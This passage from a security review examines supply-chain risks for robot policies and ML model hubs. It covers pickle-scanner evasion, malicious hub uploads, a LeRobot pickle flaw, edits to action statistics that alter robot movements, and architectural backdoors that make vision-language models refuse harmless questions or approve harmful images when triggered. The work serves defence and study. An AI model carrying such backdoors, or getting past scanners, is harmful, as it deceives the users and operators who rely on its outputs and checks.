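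The researchers reported the results to the companies and projects concerned. NVIDIA, Keras, Protect AI and PickleScan acknowledged the reports, and Protect AI, which develops ModelScan, paid a bounty of $6,000.

In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) later ran five open-source tools on 57 of PickleCloak's malicious files. PickleScan detected seven and ModelScan none. *ShadowPickle* attributes a fall in the success of older attacks to updated scanners, but these two scanners had improved little, if at all. The weights-only loader refused all 57 files.

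The July 2026 study focused on a new family of attacks with three variants. The researchers inserted each variant into 1,000 ordinary models from Hugging Face and added 3,000 unmodified models to measure false alarms. They ran the five open-source tools on all of these and uploaded a few examples to four hubs, including Hugging Face, whose five scanners brought the total to ten. The table shows the open-source tools' results for the strongest variant, the PickleCloak files and the unmodified models.

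| Tool | Strongest ShadowPickle variant detected (of 1,000) | PickleCloak files detected (of 57) | Unmodified models flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 57 | 2,834 |
| Weights-only loader | 39 | 57 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 821 | 45 | 0 |

The paper's main result, a 63% evasion rate for the strongest variant, is an average across five open-source tools, none of which performed close to that average. Two tools missed every file, the weights-only loader missed nearly all of them, ModelTracer caught most, and Fickling caught every one. But Fickling also flagged 94% of the unmodified models, so a user could learn almost nothing from its warnings. After the researchers slightly adapted the strongest variant, the weights-only loader missed every file too.

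On Hugging Face, the strongest variant got past all five scanners. The hub's version of PickleScan marked the other two variants as suspicious. Only Hugging Face scanned the uploads, so the claim that the attacks evade four hubs is weaker than it sounds. OpenCSG has a scanner but did not run it on these files, and ModelScope and GitHub have no scanner for models.

Some tools had different error rates in the two studies, which shows how much these rates depend on the test set. ModelTracer missed 47.6% of the malicious models in PickleBall's test but only about 11% across the three ShadowPickle variants. The ShadowPickle files mostly ran system commands or opened network connections, both of which ModelTracer monitors. The weights-only loader rejected 37.7% of benign models in PickleBall's test and 1.8% in the second study. The second study used text-generation models in PyTorch's usual format,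 whereas PickleBall's set included models from several libraries that store their own classes. A laboratory should therefore expect its own rejection rate to depend on the software that produced its policies.

### The claimed bypass of the weights-only loader

Pradhan and colleagues describe their strongest variant as the first known attack to get past the weights-only loader. They tested it on PyTorch 2.9.1. It works only if the victim has already installed a Python package supplied by the attacker. The two weaker variants work only if the user switches the loader off.

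The result shows less about the loader because it depends on an installed package. Importing a Python package runs its code, so someone who has installed one from an attacker may be compromised before opening any model. Still, users often install extra software because a model's page tells them to. Pradhan and colleagues found lists of required packages in 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories on Hugging Face, and OpenVLA's installation command also uses such a list. A user who checks the checkpoint carefully but installs whatever the page recommends is still exposed to this attack.

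The claim to be first is also doubtful. In April 2025, more than a year before the paper, OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025) recorded a flaw that let a malicious model run code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, even with the weights-only loader on. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) lists Ji'an Zhou as the discoverer and rates the flaw as critical. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.6.0.

NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes another flaw, published in January 2026. A crafted checkpoint could corrupt memory while the weights-only loader was opening it, potentially letting the attacker run code. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0, so the version used in the ShadowPickle test was vulnerable to it. Neither record lists installing an attacker's package as a prerequisite. ShadowPickle may be the first attack of its kind, but people had already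 found other ways past the loader.

For robot operators, these two flaws probably matter more than the ShadowPickle result, because an update fixes them but many machines don't get updates promptly. A laboratory may keep an old version of PyTorch for years because its robot software depends on it. Linux distributions can also lag. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in the bookworm and trixie releases as vulnerable to the 2026 flaw.

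PyTorch's developers had already added the loader's limitations to their security policy and the loading function's documentation in October 2025, according to the change history of PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. Pradhan and colleagues planned to disclose their attacks to PyTorch, Hugging Face and Trail of Bits, the company that makes Fickling. They also wrote patches for the weights-only loader and Fickling that check for tampering with the Python installation. The loader's patch improved its F1 score, a measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, by 19%.

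The tests excluded PickleBall, so its resistance to these attacks is unknown. It was excluded because a person has to name the library and model class before it can create an allowlist, which is impractical for thousands of models. A robotics laboratory that uses only a few policies could do this work more easily than a hub.

### What safetensors leaves open

If every array in a release is in safetensors format, nobody can use the weights files to call a function during loading. This protection doesn't depend on a complete list of dangerous functions or on the user's answer to a warning, but the program does have to open the safetensors file. Developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version in the repository for older software, and a program that opens that version isn't protected.

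A repository can also contain separate code, such as OpenVLA's Python files. A pickle scanner does not check this code, because it is in ordinary text files. The user has to read those files or pin a revision that someone trustworthy has read.

Configuration files can also select which code a program loads. For example, LeRobot's processor files name steps to import. The risk depends on which names the program accepts and what software is already installed on the computer.

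Pradhan and colleagues describe an earlier attack on other software in which a project's configuration led a library to open a malicious pickle file. All five open-source tools in their study detected the published example, which used functions that scanners already flagged. But a user would have to scan that file as well as the one labelled as the weights. Pradhan and colleagues recommend that model hubs also scan the lists of required packages.

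Pickle data can also reach a robot from outside the downloaded release. Liu and colleagues note that Python programs use pickle to exchange data between processes and across networks. If a policy runs on a separate server, as LeRobot allows, the messages between the server and the robot could be in pickle format even though the weights are not. Scanning the downloaded files would not cover those messages.

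Finally, safetensors places no limit on the values of the weights. Suppose two people fine-tune the same base checkpoint to make a robot arm hand over cups. One trains it normally, and the other adds demonstrations that teach the arm to let go whenever a red sticker is in view. The two safetensors files differ only in their weight values. They have the same size, array names and array shapes, and loading either one runs the same library code.

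Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude manipulated weights from the threats PickleBall addresses, and the other tools in these tests also look for malicious code. A perfect malware scanner would correctly pass both files because neither contains malware.

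## Evidence from public model hubs and reported incidents

The scanner tests above used files that researchers had collected or built, so they can't measure how often people come across malicious models on a public hub. Three studies have searched hubs directly, and each found malicious uploads, but they looked for harmful code, not for backdoors in weights.

### Malicious uploads found on hubs

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) covers the 4,023 most popular of the 555,755 model repositories listed on Hugging Face on 18 March 2024. The researchers downloaded these repositories, loaded 12,973 model files in an isolated environment and recorded what each file did to the computer. Their tracer, apparently the tool later studies call ModelTracer, flagged 86 files, and the researchers classed 14 of them as malicious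 after reviewing them by hand.

Nine of the 14 gave someone elsewhere control of the computer's command line. Of the other five, three opened a web browser and printed a message, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed "pwnd!". The researchers thought the people behind these five were testing the technique.

To check for files the tracer had missed, Casey and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 383 models by hand and found nothing malicious. The sample is too small to support their conclusion that the tracer had missed nothing. If the tracer had missed 50 of the 12,973 files, a random sample of 383 would contain none of them about 22% of the time.

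For *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) searched much more of the hub. They collected details of the 760,999 models on Hugging Face as of 12 July 2024 and analysed the 705,991 that were openly accessible. Their tool, MalHug, extracts suspicious code from a file and traces what the code does with data, such as sending a user's private information to an outside server. It found 91 malicious models published between March 2022 and June 2024, 76 of which used pickle or a related format.

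MalHug also found malicious loading scripts in nine of 176,386 datasets. At the time, Hugging Face's software ran such a script by default when someone loaded the dataset, though the company planned to change this. One script stole passwords and cookies from Chrome. LeRobot's dataset format doesn't include a loading script, so a robot dataset that comes with one deserves a closer look.

The newest of the three studies, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026), scanned 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, and described two of them as real-world malware. One was presented as a language model with about 300 MB of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kB. It opened a remote connection when loaded, and had 108 downloads in the three days before the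 researchers found it. The other collected details about the computer and sent them to outside servers.

| Study | What the researchers scanned | Date | Malicious | Per 100,000 scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues | 12,973 model files on Hugging Face | hub list from March 2024 | 14 | 108 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 models on Hugging Face | hub list from July 2024 | 91 | 13 |
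| Ali and Case | 145,000 new models on three hubs | uploads from March to May 2026 | 41 | 28 |

The last column varies about eightfold, mainly because the studies counted different things. Casey and colleagues counted files and started from popular repositories. Zhao and colleagues counted models across nearly the whole hub, including 133,058 repositories with no model in them. Ali and Case looked only at new uploads. The figures therefore can't show whether attacks became more or less common between 2024 and 2026.

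The three totals also can't be read as rates of attack, because they all include uploads that did little or no harm. Zhao and colleagues say that some of their 91 models were researchers' demonstrations. One person can also add many entries to a count. A single account had uploaded ten of the 91, labeling them as research and warning people not to download them, although the models did connect to outside servers. On the other hand, a scan of a hub's current contents misses anything that the hub or the uploader has already deleted.

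The tools miss some malicious files too. Ali and Case ran four other scanners on 10,000 of their models, and manual review confirmed that eight of the flagged models were malicious. Their own tool had caught five of them. If it missed the same share everywhere, the total would be about 66 instead of 41, though eight cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

Casey and colleagues report that 96% of the model files they tried were exploitable, meaning that they could insert code into 10,096 of 10,528 files and get it to run. This figure measures how easily someone could misuse the file formats, but it doesn't measure how many people have done so. It also includes 1,901 files in the exchange format ONNX, where the inserted code runs only if the victim takes an extra step. Zhao and colleagues class ONNX as safe from code injection.

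None of the three studies gives a separate count for robot policies. Their overall counts are a poor substitute, because a robot policy with safetensors weights and no code of its own contains almost nothing that these tools detect.

### How often publishers disclose training data

Someone who suspects a backdoor could look for suspicious examples in the training data, but only if the publisher has disclosed the data and made it available. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025 in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

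These are shares of downloads, so a few very popular models can change them a lot. They don't show what share of publishers disclose their data. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) counts models instead. Of the language models it covers, 76% (43,453) have no dataset listed in the field Hugging Face provides for it, though some of their publishers may have described the data elsewhere. Fine-tuned and quantised models had the lowest disclosure rates, which is a bad sign for robotics, where most people run a fine-tuned copy.

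Many models have little documentation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 67% of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face had a model card, the page where a publisher describes a model. Half of the cards contained fewer than about 240 words. Over successive rounds of fine-tuning, the cards tend to become shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

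This makes it hard to trace a model through several rounds of fine-tuning. In one example from Laufer and colleagues, a single IBM language model grew into a family of 147 models over five generations. A user of a fifth-generation model would need records from every earlier generation to find out whose data had shaped it.

Few people trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models and 95 who use them. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users looked further back than the parent. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had invited 697 publishers and 1,838 users, and people who care about documentation may have been more likely to answer.

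None of these studies reports on robot policies separately. The training settings in a LeRobot release give some of this information, but the uploader can edit them.

### Code execution through LeRobot's policy server

Attackers could exploit one serious flaw in robot software without getting anyone to download a malicious file. LeRobot lets a policy run on a server that sends actions to the computer beside the robot. According to VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC*, both computers used pickle to decode each other's messages, without encrypting the connection or checking who was at the other end. Anyone who could reach either computer over the network could therefore send it a malicious message and run code on it.

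The flaw, CVE-2026-25874, affects LeRobot versions up to and including 0.5.1. The security company VulnCheck rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, received the entry on 23 April 2026.

The developers had known about the problem for months. Another researcher reported the same flaw in December 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026). In January, the LeRobot team acknowledged the risk and said that this part of the code was experimental and needed to be almost entirely rewritten. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, said deployment security had not been a strong focus because people mostly used LeRobot for research and prototyping. Valentin Lobstein of VulnCheck, who found the flaw independently, noted that comments in the code made an automated security checker skip the risky lines.

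The flaw still had no fix when The Hacker News reported it in April, although the developers planned one for version 0.6.0. Users who upgrade can check the release notes to confirm that the fix was included. Until then, they can reduce the risk by keeping the server on a network that only trusted machines can reach.

Checks on the downloaded policy would not have prevented this, because the failure was in the connection between the server and the robot. An attacker who took over the server could change the checkpoint on disk. Checking the hashes again before the next load could reveal the change if the checking program was still intact. The attacker could also send the robot different movement commands, which no file check would reveal.

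### Re-registered model names

Programs often download a model from Hugging Face by its account name and model name. Unit 42's *Model Namespace Reuse* describes how, when the original account no longer exists, someone else can register its name, create a model with the old model name and upload different files. A program that still requests the old name then downloads the new owner's files.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. SecurityWeek reported that Vertex AI still listed a model as verified after the Hugging Face account that published it had been deleted. The researchers registered the deleted account's name and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the environment it ran in.

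A similar problem can arise when a model moves to a new account. Hugging Face normally redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working. But according to SC Media, the redirect stops if the old account is deleted and someone else registers the account name and uploads a model under the original model name. Users may not notice, because their downloads never fail.

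The failure here is treating a name as proof of who published the model. Pinning a commit would have protected existing users, as would checking the signer if the original was signed. A malware scanner might also have detected the code in Unit 42's demonstration.

The reuse of deleted account names could affect robot policies because so many come from individuals. A student might publish a useful fine-tune, then delete the account after graduating, leaving other people's training scripts pointing to the old name. The next person to register that name could supply the starting checkpoint for all of those projects. Unit 42's cases were research demonstrations and don't show that criminals have used the method against robot policies.

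### The counterfeit OpenAI release

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Someone then published a fake version on Hugging Face under the account name Open-OSS. The security company HiddenLayer identified the fake on 7 May (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). Its model card was almost identical to OpenAI's, and it included a Python file that downloaded and ran password-stealing software on Windows computers.

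The repository had more than 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. HiddenLayer considered both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated", so the download count doesn't show how many people were affected. Downloading the files was also not enough to infect a computer. The instructions told users to run a script, according to The Hacker News (2026). Hugging Face has since disabled access to the repository.

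The fake worked by copying the information that people use to choose a model. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 37.5% of users rated documentation critical to their choice, and 13.9% said the same of download statistics. Only 12.5% considered it critical that the model came from a known organisation. An impostor can copy the documentation and inflate the downloads, but can't easily publish from OpenAI's account.

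Checking the account name would have exposed the fake. Checking the signer would also have exposed it if OpenAI had signed the original. Comparing the files against the hashes on the fake page or running a pickle scan would not have helped.

A fake robot policy could be harder to spot than a fake text model. A cautious user might be suspicious of a text model that comes with a script to run, but OpenVLA's official release also contains Python files, and its instructions tell users to allow them to run. Someone could copy that release, change one of those files, and give users the same instructions.

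### Trusting the hub itself

In the cases above, the hub delivered files that an account holder had uploaded. An attacker inside the hub's own systems might be able to replace both a file and its displayed hash without taking over the publisher's account. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Hugging Face had been broken into in July. A laboratory that had recorded a policy's hashes before July could compare them with the files now on the hub, without relying on the company to work out what the intruders had reached.

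The Next Web reported in September 2026 that NVIDIA had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to keep the hub open. Once the purchase is complete, NVIDIA will both publish GR00T and run the hub that many people download it from.

Under NVIDIA's ownership, a hash shown on Hugging Face would no longer be a second company's record of what NVIDIA released, though this gives no reason to think that NVIDIA would alter anyone's files. If NVIDIA signed the Hugging Face copies of GR00T through Sigstore, the public log would provide a record outside the company's control. For policies from other laboratories, the hub would still be a separate party, though a competitor would own it.

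### Whether anyone has released a backdoored robot policy

None of these surveys or incident reports describes a deliberately backdoored robot policy in public circulation. People may so far have made them only in laboratories, or some may already be on hubs without anyone having noticed.

The first explanation fits what attackers seem to want. The real malware in these reports gave them passwords, information or control of a computer, and it could work on anyone who ran the file. A backdoored policy takes more work, and the reward is less certain. The attacker has to train a policy that performs well enough for people to use, hope that someone with a suitable robot downloads it, and then get the trigger in front of the camera. Even if all of this succeeds, the attacker gains very little if the robot is a hobbyist's arm sorting blocks.

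The second explanation is also plausible, because hardly anyone is in a position to notice. Malware often leaves signs such as an unexpected network connection. But robot policies also make ordinary mistakes, so if a robot arm drops a cup when a red sticker is in view, its owner will probably blame the lighting, the camera or a lack of training data, and may not investigate. Even a suspicious owner might have no access to the training data.

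The absence of reports is therefore weak evidence. If 50 backdoored policies were in circulation and each had a 1% chance of being discovered and reported, there would still be a 61% chance of none being reported. Nobody knows the real chance of discovery, but it is probably low without routine tests for backdoors.

A survey of published robot policies could help, but it would be much slower than a malware scan. Ali and Case could check 145,000 models because the median check took about 12 seconds. To test a policy's behaviour, researchers need a suitable robot or simulator and repeated trials, and they may not know what the trigger looks like.

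For now, attackers' weak incentives are a better reason than the lack of reports to think that backdoored robot policies are rare. Those incentives will grow as robots take on work where a failure could injure someone or cost a business money. Palma already expects more people to use LeRobot in production.

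## How files beside the weights change a robot's movements

Planting a backdoor in a policy's weights takes training data, computing time and some skill. The small files beside the weights are much easier to edit, and editing them can also change how the robot moves without changing the hash of the weights file.

Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, argues that a checkpoint does not identify a robot policy, because two robots with identical checkpoints can run different policies. Tai defines the policy that actually runs (the executable policy) as having five parts: the trained model, the processing of images and instructions before they reach it, the form in which it outputs actions, the statistics that convert those outputs into physical values, and the conventions of the robot's controller. Two installations run the same policy only if they would send the robot the same physical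 actions given the same observations. If a policy's outputs are partly random, the probabilities of those actions must match.

Controller conventions include whether a gripper value of 1 means open or closed, and how many actions the controller runs per second. If each action moves the arm 1 cm, the arm travels at 10 cm per second when the controller runs ten actions per second and at 20 cm per second when it runs twenty, even though the model's outputs are the same.

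Policies also differ in how software has to run them. *vla.cpp* (2026) describes a program that runs several VLAs, including SmolVLA, π0 and GR00T-N1.7. All three start from random numbers and refine them into an action chunk in steps, but GR00T-N1.7 numbers those steps in the opposite direction from the other two. The program on the robot's side also sets how many actions from each chunk to carry out before reading the cameras again.

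Developers often leave such details undocumented. *vla-eval* (2026), which presents a tool for testing VLAs, reproduces published scores for six codebases and reports that this required reverse-engineering how to prepare inputs.

### The arithmetic of action statistics

Tai's experiments concern only the action statistics. Developers usually compute these from the demonstrations. For each dimension of movement they record q01 and q99, the values below which 1% and 99% of the recorded actions fall. Tai writes the conversion of a scaled output z into a physical value as

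U(z) = q01 + z(q99 − q01)

An output of 0 gives the lower end of the range and an output of 1 gives the upper end. Some dimensions, commonly the gripper, skip the conversion, and a list called a mask records which ones.

If someone replaces the statistics with another set, q01′ and q99′, the physical value for the same output changes by

(q01′ − q01) + z[(q99′ − q01′) − (q99 − q01)]

The first part comes from moving the lower end of the range, and the second from making the range wider or narrower.

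Suppose the correct range for one dimension is −0.4 to 0.4 and the model outputs 0.5. The physical value is −0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.0, so an arm that takes relative movements stays still in that dimension. If the range is instead −0.2 to 0.8, the same output gives −0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.3, and the arm moves. Raising the lower end adds 0.2, and widening the range adds 0.1.

The wrong statistics can also change the arm's direction. *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* (2026) points out that this can happen when the ranges shift or when the axes scale by different amounts. If the correct statistics would move the arm 1 cm forward and 1 cm left, and the wrong ones double only the forward part, the arm travels at about 27 degrees from straight ahead instead of 45.

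Tai calls this formula "OpenVLA-style", but OpenVLA's own code uses a different scale. In *modeling_prismatic.py*, one of the Python files in the release, outputs run from −1 to 1 and the conversion is

q01 + 0.5(z + 1)(q99 − q01)

The middle of the range therefore corresponds to a normalized value of 0 in OpenVLA and 0.5 in Tai's formula. An OpenVLA output of 0.5 would give 0.2 with the first range above and 0.55 with the second. Applying Tai's formula directly to OpenVLA's outputs would double the width of the range, turning −0.4 to 0.4 into −1.2 to 0.4.

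This difference should not affect Tai's main results. Tai scaled recorded actions and then converted them back, and the choice of scale cancels out if both steps use the same one. The difference does weaken a separate check in the paper, meant to show that the result applies to OpenVLA's way of converting outputs, because that check used Tai's version of the rule and did not run OpenVLA's code.

OpenVLA's scaled outputs cannot go outside the range −1 to 1, so the statistics in `config.json` also set the largest movement the policy can request in every converted dimension. Someone who widens the range in that file also raises this limit.

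### Replaying demonstrations with the wrong statistics

Tai tested whether plausible mistakes in the statistics are large enough to matter. He took 30 recorded demonstrations from each of four LIBERO suites (Goal, Spatial, Object and Long) and scaled the actions with the correct statistics. He then converted the actions back with either the correct statistics or a set from the same family of experiments that someone could easily copy by mistake, such as one for a neighbouring suite or a mixture of suites. He replayed the converted actions in the simulator from the same starting position.

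Some demonstrations failed even with the correct statistics because replay in a simulator is not perfectly reliable. Tai excluded those demonstrations, so all the remaining ones succeeded before the substitution. The table shows how many still succeeded afterwards.

| Suite | Correct statistics | Goal statistics | Spatial statistics | Long statistics | Mixed statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
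| Goal | 28 of 28 | – | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Spatial | 26 of 26 | 4 | – | 0 | 3 |
| Object | 28 of 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long | 23 of 23 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |

In total, 23 of the 343 replays with substituted statistics succeeded. There were few demonstrations, but the effect is too large to be due to chance.

Tai also changed the statistics from the correct values to the substitute in quarter steps. For Goal with the Long statistics, successes went from 28 to 17, 7, 0 and 2. The small recovery at the end is plausible because success depends on exactly how the gripper meets an object, and a larger error can occasionally put the gripper in a better position. For Spatial with the same substitute, successes went from 26 to 9, 1, 0 and 0.

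The first step, a quarter of the full substitution, is the most worrying for anyone trying to detect tampering. The full substitution on Spatial moved the average action by 0.173, measured as a distance across the six dimensions other than the gripper. The displacement grows in proportion to the substitution, so the first step moved the average action by about 0.04, which was enough to make 17 of 26 demonstrations fail.

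Several controls support Tai's explanation. Replacing the Goal statistics with themselves left all 28 demonstrations successful, so the replay procedure did not cause the failures. No substitution changed the gripper values, so the failures did not come from a gripper opening when it should have closed. Tai's procedure filtered out recorded frames in which the robot did nothing, and switching this filter off did not change the Goal results. Two deliberately scrambled sets of statistics produced larger displacements than the plausible mistakes did, with one success out of 28 for one set and none for the other.

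### Whether a live policy would recover

Tai's robot could not react to its errors because it was replaying recorded actions. A live policy can detect that the arm has missed the cup and try to correct the movement, but its corrections go through the same wrong conversion, so it is hard to predict how much they would help.

Tests on real robots suggest that a policy can perform much worse when it runs with the wrong statistics. In *FAN*, Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained the policy π0.5 on sequences of five tasks, such as hanging up a cup or folding a towel, using separate statistics for each task. They scored each task from 0 to 100 for the steps completed, averaged over ten runs. The average score was 62.0 when they ran each task with its own statistics, and 25.9 when they ran every task with the first task's statistics. The lower average still includes the first task in each sequence,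 which had the right statistics.

Unlike Tai's replay, these tests allowed the policy to react to camera images. But Hong and colleagues changed the statistics for both the robot's state and its actions, so the policy received wrongly scaled readings of the robot's joints and also sent out wrongly scaled movements. The experiment cannot separate the two effects.

Hong and colleagues also tested statistics that were unsuitable from the start of training. They made the ranges 2.5 times wider and used them both in training and on the robot. Scores fell by about 24 points in both sequences they tried. Editing a dataset's `stats.json` before training could have a similar effect. The robot would not systematically overshoot, because the conversion would be consistent, but the policy would learn less well.

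Neither study tested an attack. The substitutions imitate mistakes, but an attacker could choose numbers for a particular effect, such as making an arm consistently reach too far to one side. Nobody has measured how precisely an attacker could control a robot this way. Tai's paper is a preprint covering one family of simulated tasks, and Tai does not present the replay failures as an estimate of how often real robots would fail.

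Unlike a backdoor, an edit to the statistics affects every movement, so a large edit should show up the first time someone runs the robot on a familiar task. A small edit is harder to recognise, because a user who sees a policy succeed in 17 of 28 attempts may conclude that it is just not very good.

### Choosing the wrong entry in an authentic file

A signature over the whole release exposes edits to the statistics file, but it does not help if the operator selects the wrong part of an authentic file.

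OpenVLA was trained on many datasets, and its configuration holds a separate set of statistics for each. In the model card's example, the user selects one set by typing `unnorm_key="bridge_orig"`. OpenVLA's code checks that an entry with this name exists, but it cannot check whether the entry suits the robot. If the user types the name of another dataset in the configuration, the program runs without a warning.

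Related software can also pick the wrong values without any tampering. The model card of *openvla oft dexverse*, a fine-tune in a variant of OpenVLA's format, describes code that looks for a dataset name in the command that starts the program. If the code finds no name on its list, it uses settings for LIBERO's seven-dimensional actions without warning the user. The publisher added a check to the start-up script, which now stops if the expected word is missing.

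Tai proposes a more general check called ExecSpec, which a laboratory can run before the model makes any predictions. It works as follows:

1. Take a set of physical actions, for example from demonstrations, and scale them with the intended statistics.
2. Convert them back twice, once with the intended statistics and once with those the robot is about to use.
3. Measure the distance between the two results for each action.
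4. Report the average distance, the largest distances and the share of actions above chosen thresholds.
5. Report whether the masks differ, whether the gripper values change and which dimensions change most.

If a release contains statistics for two robot arms and the operator of the first arm types the name of the second, every file still has the right hash and the signature is still valid. ExecSpec would compare the second arm's statistics with the intended ones and report the difference before the first arm moves.

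Tai uses a threshold of 0.20 for reporting and warns against treating it as a safety limit. When he replaced the Goal statistics with the mixed ones, only 0.3% of the test actions moved by more than 0.20, but 23 of 28 demonstrations failed. Average displacement does not reliably predict which substitution will cause more failures either. On Goal, the mixed statistics caused a smaller average displacement than the Spatial ones but more failures.

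If the two sets of statistics are supposed to be identical, requiring an exact match is safer. The measured distance is more useful when they differ for a legitimate reason, such as when someone has added demonstrations and recomputed the ranges.

### Where the intended statistics come from

ExecSpec compares the robot's statistics with a reference, so its result depends on whether that reference is correct. If a tamperer edits `config.json` and the laboratory takes both sets of numbers from that file, the distance between them is zero and the check passes. As with hashes, the reference has to come from a copy that the tamperer could not change.

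A signed release can supply the numbers, but it also needs to state which entry belongs to which robot. Tai recommends a manifest that records the checkpoint's hash, the statistics entry's name and hash, the mask, the number of action dimensions and the gripper convention. It should also record whether actions are absolute or relative, how often the controller sends them and how long it holds each one. Finally, it should include details such as camera orientation and, for policies that output chunks of actions, how many actions to carry out. ExecSpec covers only the statistics, so the laboratory would have to compare the other fields separately.

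The check also has to read the settings the running program will use. LeRobot lets users override saved processing settings when they load a policy, so comparing the files on disk could miss a change made in the loading command.

A malicious publisher could sign a manifest with the wrong statistics, but a downloader who has the training data can recompute the correct ones. If the policy was trained on several datasets, this may require the individual recorded actions, because according to *VLA Foundry* (2026), a framework for training VLAs, percentiles cannot be combined exactly from each dataset's summary. Someone who has only the summaries can at best approximate the correct ranges.

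A laboratory without the training data can record the statistics from an installation it has tested on its own robot. Later comparisons with that record would reveal any change since the test, but not whether the publisher reported the original values honestly.

### Backdoors in the model's code

Wrong statistics affect every movement, but someone who can edit the model's code can add a change that stays inactive until a trigger appears. Researchers call this an architectural backdoor because it changes the structure of the model's calculations and leaves the learned weights unchanged. It also differs from the malicious code that scanners look for, because it does arithmetic inside the model and does not need to open a file, run a system command or connect to a network.

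In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors in the code of several models that process images and text. The attacker controls this code before it is published but has no access to the user's data or computer. A word or character in the input text triggers the backdoor.

In one test, the trigger made two models refuse to answer harmless questions about images. Qwen3-VL refused every time, and LLaVA-1.5 refused 98.7% and 99.8% of the time on its two sets of questions. In another test, both models judged harmful images harmless whenever the trigger was present. A third backdoor made them identify other manufacturers' cars as BMWs more than 99% of the time.

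Accuracy without the trigger did not change, because the added calculation contributes nothing until the trigger appears. Ordinary test runs would therefore not reveal the backdoor unless one happened to include the trigger. That could easily happen with some of the triggers in the study, such as the common word "image", but is much less likely with another, a Cyrillic letter that looks identical to the Latin "o".

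The attack worked less well in an image search model because it also made searches less accurate, which a user might notice. At the setting the researchers judged best, the share of top results showing women rose from 15.2% to 65.1%, but the share of searches that found the correct image fell from 34.8% to 11.7%.

Briglia and colleagues also asked 14 machine-learning practitioners to review code for two models, each in a clean and a backdoored version. The added code made up about 1 to 1.5% of each file. In the first 15 minutes, nobody raised a security concern, and participants preferred the backdoored version in 18 of 28 choices. The researchers then told them that a backdoor might be present and gave them five more minutes. Only one participant found a backdoor, and only in one of the two models.

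The study involved only fourteen people and a few minutes of review, so it cannot establish how often a professional audit would succeed. Participants received only the relevant files, which made the task easier than a real audit in one way, but they did not know which version was the original. A downloader who has a trusted original can use a program to list every line that differs, then review only those lines instead of the whole file.

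The researchers also built a detector that flags unusual changes in the model's internal values while it runs. On Qwen3-VL, it flagged all 500 inputs with the trigger and 2.6% of normal ones; on the image search model, it flagged 92.4% of inputs with the trigger and 9.9% of normal ones. The detector can react only after the trigger appears, so it cannot show in advance that a download is safe. Briglia and colleagues say an attacker who knew about the detector could spread the change across several parts of the model to make it harder to detect.

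### How far this applies to robot policies

Briglia and colleagues attacked models closely related to the ones inside VLAs, though they did not test a robot policy. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, almost every current VLA takes its image processing and language model from an existing vision-language model. The survey's examples include Llama 2 and Qwen-VL. A robot's instruction is also text, so it could contain the same kinds of trigger.

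It is less clear whether an attacker could make the robot perform a chosen movement. The backdoors in the study pushed models towards behaviour they already had, such as refusing a request or naming a brand. A robot policy has been trained further to output movements, and many recent policies use a separate network to produce them. That training could weaken a backdoor prepared for the original model, and the study did not test whether its backdoors survive further training. Making a robot fail when it receives a certain word seems easier than making it reach for a particular object, because many different disturbances would cause a failure.

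The detector's error rates would also be a problem on a robot. If the 2.6% rate carried over to a policy that makes one prediction per second, the operator would get a false alarm about every 40 seconds.

How a policy is distributed affects who could plant such a backdoor. Anyone who republishes OpenVLA could put one in its Python files. A LeRobot release contains no model code, so an attacker would have to put the backdoor in the library or an extra package.

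If the publisher planted the backdoor before signing, the signature will be valid, but the weights file may still contain evidence of it. In the researchers' Qwen3-VL example, the backdoor stores an extra array alongside the learned weights, which would show up in a comparison with the original model's array names. Another implementation might not leave this trace.

Comparing the Python files in a fine-tune of OpenVLA with the official ones is an easy first step. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights and the statistics but usually doesn't require changes to the model's code, so any difference should have an explanation that the downloader can check.

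## Experiments with poisoned robot demonstrations

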